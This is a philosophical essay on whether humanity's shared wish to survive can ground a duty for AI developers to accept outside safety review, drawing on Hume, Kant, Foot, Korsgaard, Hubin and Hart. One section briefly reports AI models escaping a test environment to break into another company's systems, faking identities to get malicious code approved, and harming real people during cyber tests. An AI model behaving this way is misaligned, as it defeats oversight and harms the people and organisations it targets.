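# Can Shared Goals Ground AI Safety Requirements?

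## What it takes for a goal to ground a requirement

People who call for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to a goal their audience already has, usually human survival. Some researchers and philosophers expect that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently powerless. If they are right, safety measures serve something people want whatever their politics or religion. The appeal is attractive because people can agree that they would rather not die without first settling what makes acts right or wrong. It is much less clear whether the appeal can oblige anyone to do anything. Perhaps it is only advice for people who have the goal, and no use against anyone else.

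One possible rule, the review requirement, would bar developers from releasing a model more capable than any now in use until outside reviewers accept a written argument that the model is safe. An everyday argument for the rule goes like this.

1. Everyone wants humanity to survive.
2. Without the review requirement, human survival is at serious risk.
3. So developers must obey the review requirement.

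The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, though few people would object on first hearing. A developer who wanted to resist the conclusion could do so at four points.

"Everyone" is an exaggeration, because a few people say they would accept the end of humanity, and they can reject the first premise. A more common difficulty is that people want many other things besides survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, still intends to have a smoke. The head of an AI company could similarly sincerely want humanity to survive and still intend to ship a model in March. So it matters how much people want the goal and what they would give up for it.

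A measure may also be helpful for a goal without being necessary. This is hard to judge here because the second premise is about risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% without outside review and 2% with it. Humanity probably survives either way, so review isn't necessary for survival. At most, it is necessary for getting the risk down to 2%. If that is the goal, the first premise has to be that everyone wants the risk to be that low, even with the drawbacks of review, which is much less obvious than that everyone wants to live.

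Even if both premises are true, they only state facts, one about people's minds and the other about causes and effects. Nothing in them explains where the "must" in the conclusion comes from.

The last difficulty is that a goal everyone shares is supposed to create a duty for developers in particular. Everyone in a town may want the bridge mended, but if the job takes ten welders and nine are staying at home, it doesn't follow that the tenth must turn up. A common goal, which each person has separately, may differ here from a joint goal, which people have undertaken to pursue together. Either way, getting from what "we" want to what "you" must do requires a separate argument.

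### Reasons, requirements and grounds

A requirement here is something an agent must do, so that not doing it is a fault and not merely a missed opportunity. A reason is weaker, because it counts in favour of doing something but can be outweighed by other considerations. Fine weather is a reason to walk to work, for example, but nobody does wrong by taking the bus. It is easy to show that developers have some reason to accept outside review, since they have some reason to do almost anything that makes a disaster slightly less likely, but it is harder to show that they must accept it.

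To ground a requirement is to supply the facts or principles that make it hold. A ground is different from a motive. A driver who slows down outside a school because she has seen a police car wants to avoid a fine, but her duty to slow down comes from the danger to the children. Similarly, even if most developers turned out to accept review because they wish to survive, that wish might not be what makes review obligatory.

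Philosophers have tried to write down how an "ought" passes from an end to the means. Two of the simplest candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry are these, where E is the end and M the means:

- Ought Sufficiency: if a person ought to achieve E, and doing M would be enough to achieve it, then that person ought to do M.
- Ought Necessity: if a person ought to achieve E, and there is no way of achieving it without doing M, then that person ought to do M.

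Ought Sufficiency looks false. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska. They could fly there, but the fare is more than the job pays, and a merchant ship will carry them for free. Presumably they ought not to fly. So it matters a lot whether outside review is the only way to keep the risk down, or whether alternatives such as tighter security inside the companies or a halt to training would also work. If they would, a developer can agree that it ought to keep the risk down and still reject review.

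Ought Necessity does better but also has problems. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and must first accept the commission. If he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. Unless he ought to accept anyway, a necessary step can fail to be something one ought to take, because the remaining steps won't follow. A developer might make the same argument about submitting to review when its rivals don't.

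Both principles have a more basic limit. They let us derive a further "ought" only once someone has established that one *ought* to pursue the end, but the everyday argument starts from an end that people *want*.

### Kinds of "ought"

A hypothetical requirement holds for an agent only because of something the agent wants or intends. If you mean to catch the 8:15 train, you must leave the house by eight, but if you decide to stay at home, that requirement no longer applies. A categorical requirement holds whatever the agent wants. You must not push a stranger off the platform, even if you would enjoy it or do not care about the stranger.

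An "ought" can also rest on different kinds of consideration. Prudential reasons come from the agent's interests over a lifetime, which may differ from what the agent cares about now. A thirty-year-old has a prudential reason to save for old age even if she never thinks about it. Moral requirements typically concern what people owe to each other, such as visiting a friend in hospital after promising to. Legal requirements come from the law. A driver must stop at a red light even when nobody else is on the road, because the statute makes no exception for that case.

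Law and morality can each require something the other doesn't. If a government wrote the review requirement into law, developers would be legally bound by it, but that wouldn't settle whether they had a duty before the law existed or whether the government had a duty to pass it. An argument from survival could be meant to establish a legal requirement, a prior duty on developers or a duty on the government to legislate, and people who use it don't always make clear which.

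### From "is" to "ought"

The missing "must" in the everyday argument is an example of a general problem that David Hume raised in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switch to "ought" and "ought not" without explaining the change. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" how the second kind of statement could be deduced from the first. Later philosophers took from this the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is, which is known as the is-ought gap.

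Interpreters dispute whether Hume meant quite that. It was the dominant reading in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, and R. M. Hare endorsed the thesis, which he called "Hume's Law". Others think Hume was making the narrower point that people can't first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone and also need some feeling of approval or disapproval.

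As a thesis of logic, the is-ought gap also has awkward cases. From "the sun is yellow" it follows that either the sun is yellow or murder is wrong, which contains a moral word but gives no guidance about what to do. In a more interesting example, John Searle argues that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay him. The natural reply is that this relies on an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises. If Searle is right, a developer that had promised to submit its models for review ought to do so, but the requirement would come from the promise and not from the developer's wish to survive.

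A bridge principle is a normative premise that connects a fact, such as what people want, to a conclusion about what ought to be done. The reply to Searle makes a premise of this kind explicit. The everyday argument needs at least one bridge principle, and the choice of principle makes a large difference, as two candidates show.

One candidate is the instrumental principle that whoever intends an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. The classic treatments of this topic are Kant's and Philippa Foot's accounts of hypothetical imperatives. The principle draws on the premise about what people want, though only approximately, because intending is stronger than wanting. But a developer can comply with it by giving up the end. The principle is also sensitive to belief, because a person is incoherent if they intend an end, believe that a certain step is necessary for it and refuse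 to take that step. A developer who doesn't believe that review is necessary, because it thinks its model is harmless, isn't incoherent even if it is wrong about the model. Philosophers largely agree that the incoherent person violates some requirement, but they disagree about which one and whether the person ought to respect it.

Another candidate is the principle that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without a good enough justification. This principle binds developers whatever they want. But it is a substantial moral claim, and once the argument includes it, the premise that everyone wants to survive matters much less. That premise may help explain why the risk is bad for the people who bear it, but the developer's own goals no longer matter.

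If the means to one of your ends would be wicked or crazy, you ought not to take them. Jonathan Way makes this point in *Instrumental Rationality*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, against the simpler principle that whoever has an end ought to take the means, with no option of giving up the end instead. He grants that the principle is a natural thought. The Stanford entry has the case of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button has a kind of coherence, but hardly anyone would conclude that he ought to press it.

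Weakening "ought" to "has a reason" doesn't remove the problem. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) discusses the bootstrapping objection to the idea that intending an end directly provides a reason to take the means. If it did, a person could create a reason just by making a decision, which seems too easy. For example, someone with no reason to count the tiles on the bathroom floor could decide to count them and would then have a reason to fetch a torch.

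One way out is to say that the reasons for the means come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing, not from the person's having adopted it. This view has problems when several ends are equally permissible and the agent has simply picked one, but survival may not be that sort of end. The view would, however, change the everyday argument. If developers have reason to protect humanity because human survival is *valuable*, the first premise should be about value, and the fact that nearly everyone wants to survive is at best evidence that survival is worth wanting. Hume would have denied that reason can show even that survival is worth wanting, since he thought it can't criticise ends at all. He held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratched finger need not be going against reason.

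### What "AI safety" covers

The other loose word in the review requirement is "safe". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include catastrophes such as large-scale terrorism with the help of AI, as well as biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy. The definition excludes, among other things, work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and work on using AI to help people flourish.

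They argue against two narrower conceptions of AI safety that they find in how people in the field talk and behave. On the first, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. The second treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. This would exclude proposals for governing AI that don't use engineering methods. The review requirement is such a proposal, but their broader account includes it in AI safety.

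The broad account is probably better for most purposes, but it exposes a limit in the everyday argument. Human survival doesn't depend on whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly. If "safe" means unlikely to cause serious harm of any kind, the wish to survive supports only part of what reviewers would check. If it means unlikely to end humanity, the argument fits the rule better, but reviewers could accept a model that hands out people's medical records. Someone who wants the broader rule has to appeal to a broader goal, such as not being harmed, and people differ more over which harms they would make sacrifices to avoid.

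### The demand for safety in December 2026, and what review would cost

AI companies already face this situation. In July 2026, models from the American developer OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* described British government tests in which models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had invented identities and tried, without success, to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, so much depends on catching bad behaviour as it happens. The institute's pre-release testing suggests that this is getting harder. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence &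 Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Precautions are also expensive. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. The company described significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

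Aviation and nuclear power use written arguments like the one in the review requirement. These are called "safety cases", which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats them as something to aim for, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

Outside reviewers exist too, but without the power that the review requirement would give them. The AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October. It does not approve or ban them. In September Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting the institute test it first, although similar bodies in the United States had access, according to ITPro's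 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was a missed opportunity at worst under a voluntary scheme, but the review requirement would put a developer at fault for releasing such a model without any outside acceptance. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help the industry develop standards and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

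Having to obey the review requirement would take some control over release dates away from a developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's internal safety requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed longer to meet them. OpenAI chose those delays itself, but under the review requirement someone else would partly control the timetable. Reviewers can also have delays of their own. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A developer waiting on those tests would have been held up through no fault of its own, perhaps while a rival with a different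 reviewer went ahead. The developer would also have to give outsiders access to its most valuable model and accept that they might not approve it.

The rule might also come too late to prevent some of the danger. It applies when a developer releases a model, but the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment. OpenAI now thinks structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any large training run of the kind it paused in August, well before release. A developer who argued that survival depends on controls during training, not on a review at the end, would have a serious objection to the second premise.

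## Safety as advice to anyone who does not want everyone to die

Someone arguing for safety could deny needing a bridge principle and offer the argument as advice, in the way that a stranger at a station might tell you which train goes to Leeds. If you don't want to go to Leeds, you can ignore the stranger, who never claimed that you should. Roger Dearnaley (2025) argued like this in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. A commenter accused him of hiding a moral claim, and their dispute is a good test of whether advice about survival contains an "ought".

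### The exchange on LessWrong

Dearnaley's post is mostly about what "human values" should mean for AI systems that try to learn them, but he also warns against giving moral weight to very capable AI systems, which would mean counting their interests for their own sake. He thinks humans evolved moral concern as a way of cooperating with other creatures that have interests of their own. People can't redesign those creatures, but they could build an AI system that cares only about human wellbeing. If they instead granted rights to a powerful system that didn't share their interests, they might give it power it couldn't have taken, which he calls an extinction-level risk. He tells philosophers that his strong recommendation against doing this is prudential, not normative.

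The commenter found the advice obnoxious and the assurance worse. The commenter thought a sentient being's suffering matters even if caring about it is dangerous, and denied that people have to choose between giving such a being moral weight and avoiding extinction, since they could keep a dangerous system in storage until they knew how to look after it safely. Dearnaley had no problem with that plan if it could work, but he didn't accept that he had been moralising.

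Dearnaley replied that "If you do X, everyone will die" is a factual claim, which may be true or false. It would become a moral argument only if he added that everyone dying is wrong, and he had deliberately left that out. He concluded only that if you don't want everyone to die, you should avoid X. An alien who hated humans could accept the same fact and eagerly do X. He guessed that about 99.9% of people, including sociopaths, would avoid it. Dearnaley doesn't believe in objective moral truths, and he wanted an argument that people could accept without first agreeing about ethics. He admitted that he expected nearly all his readers to supply the missing moral premise. The commenter took this as a confession that he had "normative intent" and was hiding it to avoid criticism.

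Both of them have some evidence on their side. The alien is a fair test of whether Dearnaley's advice assumes that extinction is wrong. If it did, it would condemn the alien, and it doesn't. But in his first reply to the commenter, before he gave this defence, he called "don't kill everyone" "a very basic moral precept" and warned about "aiding and abetting" the killing or enslavement of every human. That phrase implies wrongdoing, and merely ignoring advice that doesn't suit you isn't wrongdoing. Most likely, he holds a moral view and also has an argument that doesn't use it. That leaves open whether the argument is free of all norms, as he claims.

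### What the "therefore" adds

Dearnaley's argument has two lines.

1. If you do X, everyone will die.
2. Therefore, if you don't want everyone to die, don't do X.

X was giving moral weight to very capable AI, but it could also be releasing a powerful model without outside review. The first line is about causes and effects. The second is harder to classify because it could only restate the first, meaning that avoiding X is necessary for survival. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's account, treats the question of how someone could achieve an end as a theoretical one about what is the case. A railway timetable, for example, shows how to reach a place without being a recommendation to go there. If the second line only restates the first, it contains no norm, but it isn't advice either.

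If it is advice, something has to connect the fact to the recommendation. Suppose Tom wants humanity to survive more than he wants anything else. He accepts that X would kill everyone, and he does X anyway, for no particular reason. Most people would say that Tom has gone wrong. The first line can't explain how, since he agrees with it. His desire for humanity to survive can't explain it either, because that is only a second fact, and on the usual reading of Hume no number of facts adds up to an "ought". Tom has violated the instrumental principle. That principle is a norm, though not a moral one, and it would also apply to the alien if the alien wanted humans dead and refused to do X for no reason.

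The commenter was right that the advice contains a norm, but the norm need not be a moral one. Dearnaley could fairly reply that nobody objects to this norm, so relying on it does not weaken his argument. Most philosophers have also considered it uncontroversial, and Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, complains that they have hardly asked what gives it its authority.

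Korsgaard's argument against Hume's followers starts from the premise that a principle can guide you only if you could fail to follow it. On her reading, Hume thought that a person's end is whatever he wants most, and that his actions show what that is. If so, Tom can't fail to pursue his ends, because doing X shows that he wanted to do X more than he wanted humanity to survive. For failure to be possible, Tom's ends must be separate from what he actually does, and Korsgaard sees two ways to separate them. We could say that his ends are what he has reason to want, but then reason judges ends as well as means. Or we could say that his ends are what he "really" wants, even when something else tempts him. Then we must add that he ought to follow the real want over the temptation, and this "ought" isn't justified as a means to anything. She concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand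 alone", meaning that nobody has to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends that people must have.

Dearnaley relied on the instrumental "ought" because it seemed to commit him to so little. But if Korsgaard is right, it depends on an "ought" about ends, which he was trying to avoid.

The most helpful reply for him comes from Donald Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). Hubin thinks it is easy to explain how people go wrong by their own standards. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and keeps the peace because she believes her mother will ease off, but only standing up to her mother would work. Amelia is pursuing the wrong thing given what she values, and we can tell her so without judging her values.

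That still doesn't explain why Amelia's values should count for anything, and Hubin accepts that saying they do isn't itself a claim about means. He answers with a comparison from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid because it meets the tests in the legal system's most basic rule. Hart held that the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, and that people simply accept it. Asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. In the same way, Hubin says, an action is advisable for Amelia because of how it relates to her values, which need no further endorsement from reason.

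That is probably free enough of moral commitment to be what Dearnaley wanted.

 

Hubin can say what is advisable for people whose values he rejects, and he admits that his account lowers expectations of such advice. He would urge a committed Nazi to act against the reasons that the Nazi's own values supply. Similarly, an adviser can tell the alien in the LessWrong thread that X would serve its purposes and still hope that it never does X. But the adviser is judging an action by one person's values, which doesn't settle what that person should do all things considered. Such advice falls far short of showing that a developer *must* accept outside review.

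Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, first written between 2000 and 2003, goes further and denies that there is any instrumental norm. He argues that a real command of reason must be one that a person could break and that any reasoning person could recognise as a fair demand, and that no version of the instrumental principle meets both conditions. If Finlay is right, Dearnaley was right that his own advice contains no norm, but Tom hasn't broken one either. The advice can then only inform people who were already going to act on their wish to live.

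### Skill, prudence and morality

Kant's classification of imperatives in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) helps to classify advice about survival. As Philippa Foot explains in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, he contrasted categorical imperatives with rules of skill and rules of prudence, both of which he called hypothetical.

Rules of skill describe how to achieve an end, whether or not the end is worth pursuing. In Kant's example, a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as rules of skill. Prudence differs because it rests on an end that we can presume everyone has, their own happiness. "If you want to be happy, look after your health" is still conditional, but Kant thought that human nature guarantees that the condition holds. He spoke of *counsels* of prudence because nobody knows exactly what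 will make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be miserable.

"Avoid X, or everyone will die" looks like a rule of skill, since the alien can use it as well as anyone. Dearnaley tries to move it closer to prudence with his figure of 99.9%. He thinks he can presume that each reader wants humanity to survive, so he doesn't ask. Survival suits this role better than happiness in one respect, because it is fairly clear whether humanity has survived. The advice could therefore be more definite than Kant's counsels.

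The presumption is weaker, though. Kant thought that people can't help having their own happiness as an end, whereas a few people do lack the goal of human survival. Humanity's survival also mostly benefits people other than the agent, unlike the agent's own happiness. A developer aged 80 has an obvious personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe next year, but may have hardly any in avoiding one in 2090. She may care a great deal about the later one, but out of concern for others rather than prudence. So Dearnaley's advice is "prudential" only where the danger is near enough to threaten the reader or the reader's own projects.

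Even if everyone shared the goal, the imperative wouldn't be categorical. It would apply to each person because they happened to have the goal, and it would stop applying to anyone who lost it. A moral requirement is supposed to apply whatever a person's goals are, though Foot came to doubt that it does.

### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) could make Dearnaley's retreat to advice seem like less of a concession. If moral demands also depend on what people care about, he loses nothing by leaving morality out.

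A moral "should" applies even to people who don't care, but that doesn't prove Kant's view that moral demands give everyone a reason to act. In *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, Bruce Hauptli (2013) goes through Foot's argument for this in detail. We tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he wants to go home, and we take the "should" back if it turns out that he doesn't. We don't take back a moral "should" when someone turns out not to care, but etiquette works in the same way. By its rules, someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person. The rule still applies to a man who thinks it is nonsense, but hardly anyone believes that it gives him a reason to comply. The rules of a club are similar.

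Foot then looked for something that morality might have and etiquette lacks. Parents teach moral rules more strictly, but strict teaching doesn't give anyone a reason to follow them. Some philosophers had claimed that ignoring morality is irrational, but she didn't think they had shown it. She compared the feeling that we "have to" do what morality demands to the feeling of falling, which you can have without believing that you are moving downwards.

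Philippa Foot thought Kant was wrong to assume that anyone who acts on a hypothetical imperative acts out of self-interest. People can care directly about the suffering of others. A developer who accepts outside review because she can't bear the thought of millions of people dying is acting on something she cares about, but it would be odd to call her selfish or look for an ulterior motive.

One objection to Foot's account is that it excuses people who don't care about others. Foot accepted that a developer who doesn't mind whether other people live may be right that he has no reason to protect them. But the moral "ought" still applies to him, just as the rule about invitations applies to people who don't care about etiquette, and we can still call him callous and reckless. We only have to give up the claim that he is irrational, and Foot thought that people who relied on that claim were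 crediting "ought" with a kind of magic. Protecting people can therefore still be a requirement of a sort, because the developer is at fault by moral standards, even if those standards may give him no reason to act.

Foot also denied that this would weaken morality in practice. During the siege of Leningrad, each person's protection from the German army depended only on the devotion that other citizens happened to feel for the city, and this didn't seem to trouble them. The encyclopedia article *Philippa Foot* quotes her as saying that we are volunteers in the army of virtue and not conscripts. Her reply may not carry over to AI. Leningrad could hold out even if some of its people shirked, but if a single developer can cause a catastrophe by releasing a single model, voluntary commitment isn't enough unless every such developer shares it.

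According to the same article, Foot thought at this stage that everyone has reason to cultivate courage, temperance and prudence, whatever they want, and that only the reasons for justice and benevolence depend on what a person cares about. On this view, any developer would have a reason to avoid getting himself killed, even if he were indifferent to his own future, but only a developer who cared about other people would have a reason to avoid killing them.

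In *Volunteers and Conscripts*, a 2020 paper on Foot and the amoralist, Nakul Krishna asks whether a system this contingent deserves to be called a morality. Foot herself later abandoned it. *Philippa Foot on Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, a guide for teachers by Women in Parenthesis, notes that she came to reject the comparison with etiquette. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she judged people somewhat as a naturalist judges living things, by what members of their species need. She held that a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective as a wolf, and that a person who ignores what others need is defective as a human being, in both reasoning and conduct.

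Foot had come under the influence of Warren Quinn, who doubted that wanting something gives anyone a reason to pursue it. Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off, for no further purpose. The disposition alone didn't seem to give him even a weak reason to turn one on. Hubin replies that a mere disposition isn't the same as valuing something, which seems right as far as it goes. But if Quinn and the later Foot are correct, a developer has reason to protect people because of what people need, whether or not the developer shares the goal, and Dearnaley's "if" is unnecessary.

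### Murdering well, or giving up murder

Suppose that developers do have the goal. What the instrumental principle then demands of them depends on where the "ought" goes. With E for the end and M for a means that the person believes is necessary, the two readings are:

- Narrow: if you intend E, you ought to do M.
- Wide: you ought to (do M if you intend E).

The names refer to how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. On the narrow reading, it governs only the means, so if you intend E, it follows that you ought to do M. On the wide reading, it governs the whole conditional, so it follows only that you ought either to do M or to stop intending E.

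The narrow reading, which is the simpler principle that Jonathan Way rejected, has terrible implications for people with bad aims. If a man intends to poison his uncle and knows that only a large dose will kill him, it implies that he ought to give the large dose. In Finlay's example, a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, but discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. The reasonable thing to do is to give up on the ring, but the narrow principle doesn't allow that option. John Broome and others therefore prefer the wide reading, on which the poisoner can satisfy the principle by leaving his uncle alone.

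A developer who intends that humanity survive, believes that this requires outside review, and refuses review can also give up the intention. She can do so without becoming the alien, because she can still hope that humanity survives, as most people hope for world peace, while no longer aiming to bring it about.

Finlay explains why the principle can apply only to what people intend, not to what they want, which leaves this escape open. Suppose someone values world peace and comes to believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half of the world's population. He won't do that, and it would be absurd to call him irrational for continuing to value peace. Wants can be idle or wishful, and people can't drop them at will. Only an intention commits a person to the means. This is a problem for Dearnaley's 99.9%, which is a guess about how many people *want* to avoid extinction. The number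 who intend to prevent it, in the sense of having taken that on as an aim, must be far smaller.

In a footnote, Finlay mentions Mark Schroeder's point that a person could also escape the demand by no longer believing that the means is a means to their end. Finlay sets this aside because nobody recommends it as rational. But it is easy to imagine a company doing it. A developer under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to persuade itself that review isn't necessary, and any complaint would then have to be about how it formed that belief.

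The wide reading yields a firm duty if we add the premise that a developer ought to intend that humanity survive. Since the wide reading says that the developer ought to (accept review if it intends this), it follows on the usual logic of "ought" that the developer ought to accept review. It can no longer avoid the duty by giving up the goal. Korsgaard's required ends would support the added premise. But the argument then relies on the claim that developers *ought* to have the goal, and it would be just as strong if very few people actually had it.

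### When a measure only lowers the risk

The discussion so far has assumed that X kills everyone, or that review is necessary for survival. Dearnaley's original post was more careful than the slogan he defended in the comments. It described granting moral weight to very capable AI as a *risk* of extinction, because doing so might give power to systems that can't yet be trusted with it. Nearly all real safety measures also address a risk rather than a certainty, and the instrumental principle gives little guidance about them.

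Suppose that some measure would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, and that it never makes things worse. Of 100 equally likely futures, humanity survives in 95 even without the measure, so the measure isn't necessary for survival. Humanity dies out in four despite the measure, so it isn't sufficient either. The measure saves humanity only in the remaining one. A developer can intend that humanity survive, believe these figures and still refuse the measure, without Tom's incoherence.

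The developer needs to know whether that one case in 100 is worth the price. Let V be the value that the developer places on human survival compared with extinction, and let C be the cost of the measure in the same units. With the measure, the expected value is 0.96 × V − C. Without it, the expected value is 0.95 × V. So the measure is worth taking only if

0.01 × V > C.

If V is 1,000, the measure is worth taking as long as the harm it does is below 10. A developer who rates the harm of a delay at 6 should accept it, and one who rates it at 15 should refuse. Both want humanity to survive, perhaps equally, but they disagree about how bad the delay is, and their shared goal can't settle that. Someone who cares enough about survival will accept almost any harm from a delay, but Dearnaley's 99.9% is only the share of people who want humanity to survive and doesn't measure how strongly they want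 it.

The cost of the alternatives matters too. If tighter security would also reduce the risk to 4% at half the cost of review, the goal of survival gives a developer no reason to choose review. The commenter's suggestion of storing dangerous AI systems was an objection of this kind, since it offered an alternative way to avoid the danger, without denying AI systems moral weight.

Another weakness of the formula is that someone has to find out what V is. One method, popular among economists, is to infer people's values from their choices. Hubin, building on a point by Amartya Sen, shows that this makes the theory trivial. If we infer V from a developer's refusal of the measure, we will conclude that V was less than 100 × C and that the developer was right to refuse. He compares such a theory to the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that the sun obeys him but orders it to set only when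 it would set anyway. To criticise a developer, we need evidence about its values that doesn't come from the decision in question. A company's public statements that extinction would be the worst thing imaginable might be such evidence, if they are sincere.

Taken as advice, the argument from survival would bind a developer to the review requirement only if the developer intends that humanity survive and believes review is necessary for that, or values survival enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh the burden of review. The duty lapses if the developer gives up that intention, stops believing review is necessary, finds a less burdensome way to get the same reduction, or turns out to value survival less than it said.

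## H. L. A. Hart's argument from survival

In *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that any workable society of people who want to live must have certain rules, such as a ban on killing. Advice about survival gives no reason to act to anyone who gives up the aim of surviving, but Hart thought that nobody can give up that aim when discussing how people should live together. His argument is the best-known attempt to derive rules from survival as a shared aim.

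Hart was an unlikely person to make this argument because he was a legal positivist, who held that a law can be wicked and still be a law. His opponents in the natural law tradition thought human laws are valid only if they conform to principles that reason can discover. They also tended to believe that human beings have a proper end, as an acorn has the end of becoming an oak, but they disagreed about what that end is. Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect, and Aquinas included the knowledge of God. Hart kept only survival, and called the rules it supports the "minimum content of natural law".

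### From wanting to live to having rules

The argument has five steps.

1. Most people, most of the time, want to go on living. This is just a fact, and it could have been otherwise.
2. Concepts such as danger, harm, need and cure presuppose that wish, because people use them to judge things by what they contribute to survival.
3. Anyone who asks how people should live together has already assumed that they aim to live. The subject is arrangements for continued existence, not "those of a suicide club".
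4. Given some obvious facts about human beings and their surroundings, a society without certain rules could not serve that aim.
5. So any workable society must have those rules.

The third step matters most. Hart points out that the question makes little sense unless people want to live, just as asking which opening White should play makes little sense unless White is trying to win. He doesn't try to prove that people ought to want to live.

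The obvious facts in the fourth step are five truisms:

- **Human vulnerability.** People sometimes attack each other, and their bodies are easy to injure. So a society needs rules against killing and violence. Hart asks what point there could be in having any other rules without these.
- **Approximate equality.** People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. So everyone has reason to accept a system of mutual restraint and compromise.
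- **Limited altruism.** Angels would never be tempted to harm anyone and wouldn't need rules against it. Devils who would destroy others at any cost to themselves wouldn't keep such rules. People are somewhere in between, so rules of restraint are both necessary and possible.
- **Limited resources.** Food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, and crops won't grow if anyone may walk over the field. So there must be some form of property, though not necessarily private property. People also divide up their work, so they need rules for trading and for making binding promises.
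- **Limited understanding and strength of will.** Most people can see that these rules benefit them, but some will cheat if they can. So there must be organised punishment, mainly to assure those who would obey anyway that the cheats won't take advantage of them.

Hart thought that members of a society without these rules would have no reason to obey any rules voluntarily. Unless enough people cooperate voluntarily, nobody can force the others to. The "must" in the conclusion therefore depends on the facts. In an earlier lecture, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined people who had shells like giant land crabs and could extract food from the air. These people would not need rules against violence and theft. For people as they are, he was willing to call the rules a "natural" necessity.

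Thomas Hobbes had made an argument with the same structure in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that without a common power over them, people would live in a war of everyone against everyone. They are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others, so nobody is safe. Hobbes defined a law of nature as a rule of reason that forbids a man to do what destroys his own life. From this he derived the rules that people should seek peace where they can hope to get it, give up as much liberty as they want others to give up, and keep their agreements. He admitted that these rules are theorems about what preserves people, and only loosely "laws". He also thought that a man who kept them while nobody else did would make himself prey, which is why people need a sovereign with the power to enforce them. Hart gave force a smaller role, since a sovereign can't coerce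 anybody unless enough people already support the system.

### Whom the argument gives a reason, and for what

Hart's conclusion gives people who share a common life a reason to *have* rules of a certain kind, but it may not give each of them a reason to obey those rules. A thief can agree that every society needs property and still prefer to steal. The head of an AI company could agree that society needs outside review and hope that it applies mainly to her competitors. Hart expected that some people would always want the protection of the rules without the restrictions, and his answer was to punish those who broke them.

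Hart separately explained what makes breaking a rule a fault. People who accept a rule take what he called the internal point of view, which means they treat it as a standard and criticise themselves and others for departing from it. They needn't accept it on moral grounds. Some accept it out of long-term self-interest or concern for others, and some just follow everyone else. So if a society accepted the review requirement, a developer who ignored it would be at fault by that society's standards, whatever the developer wanted.

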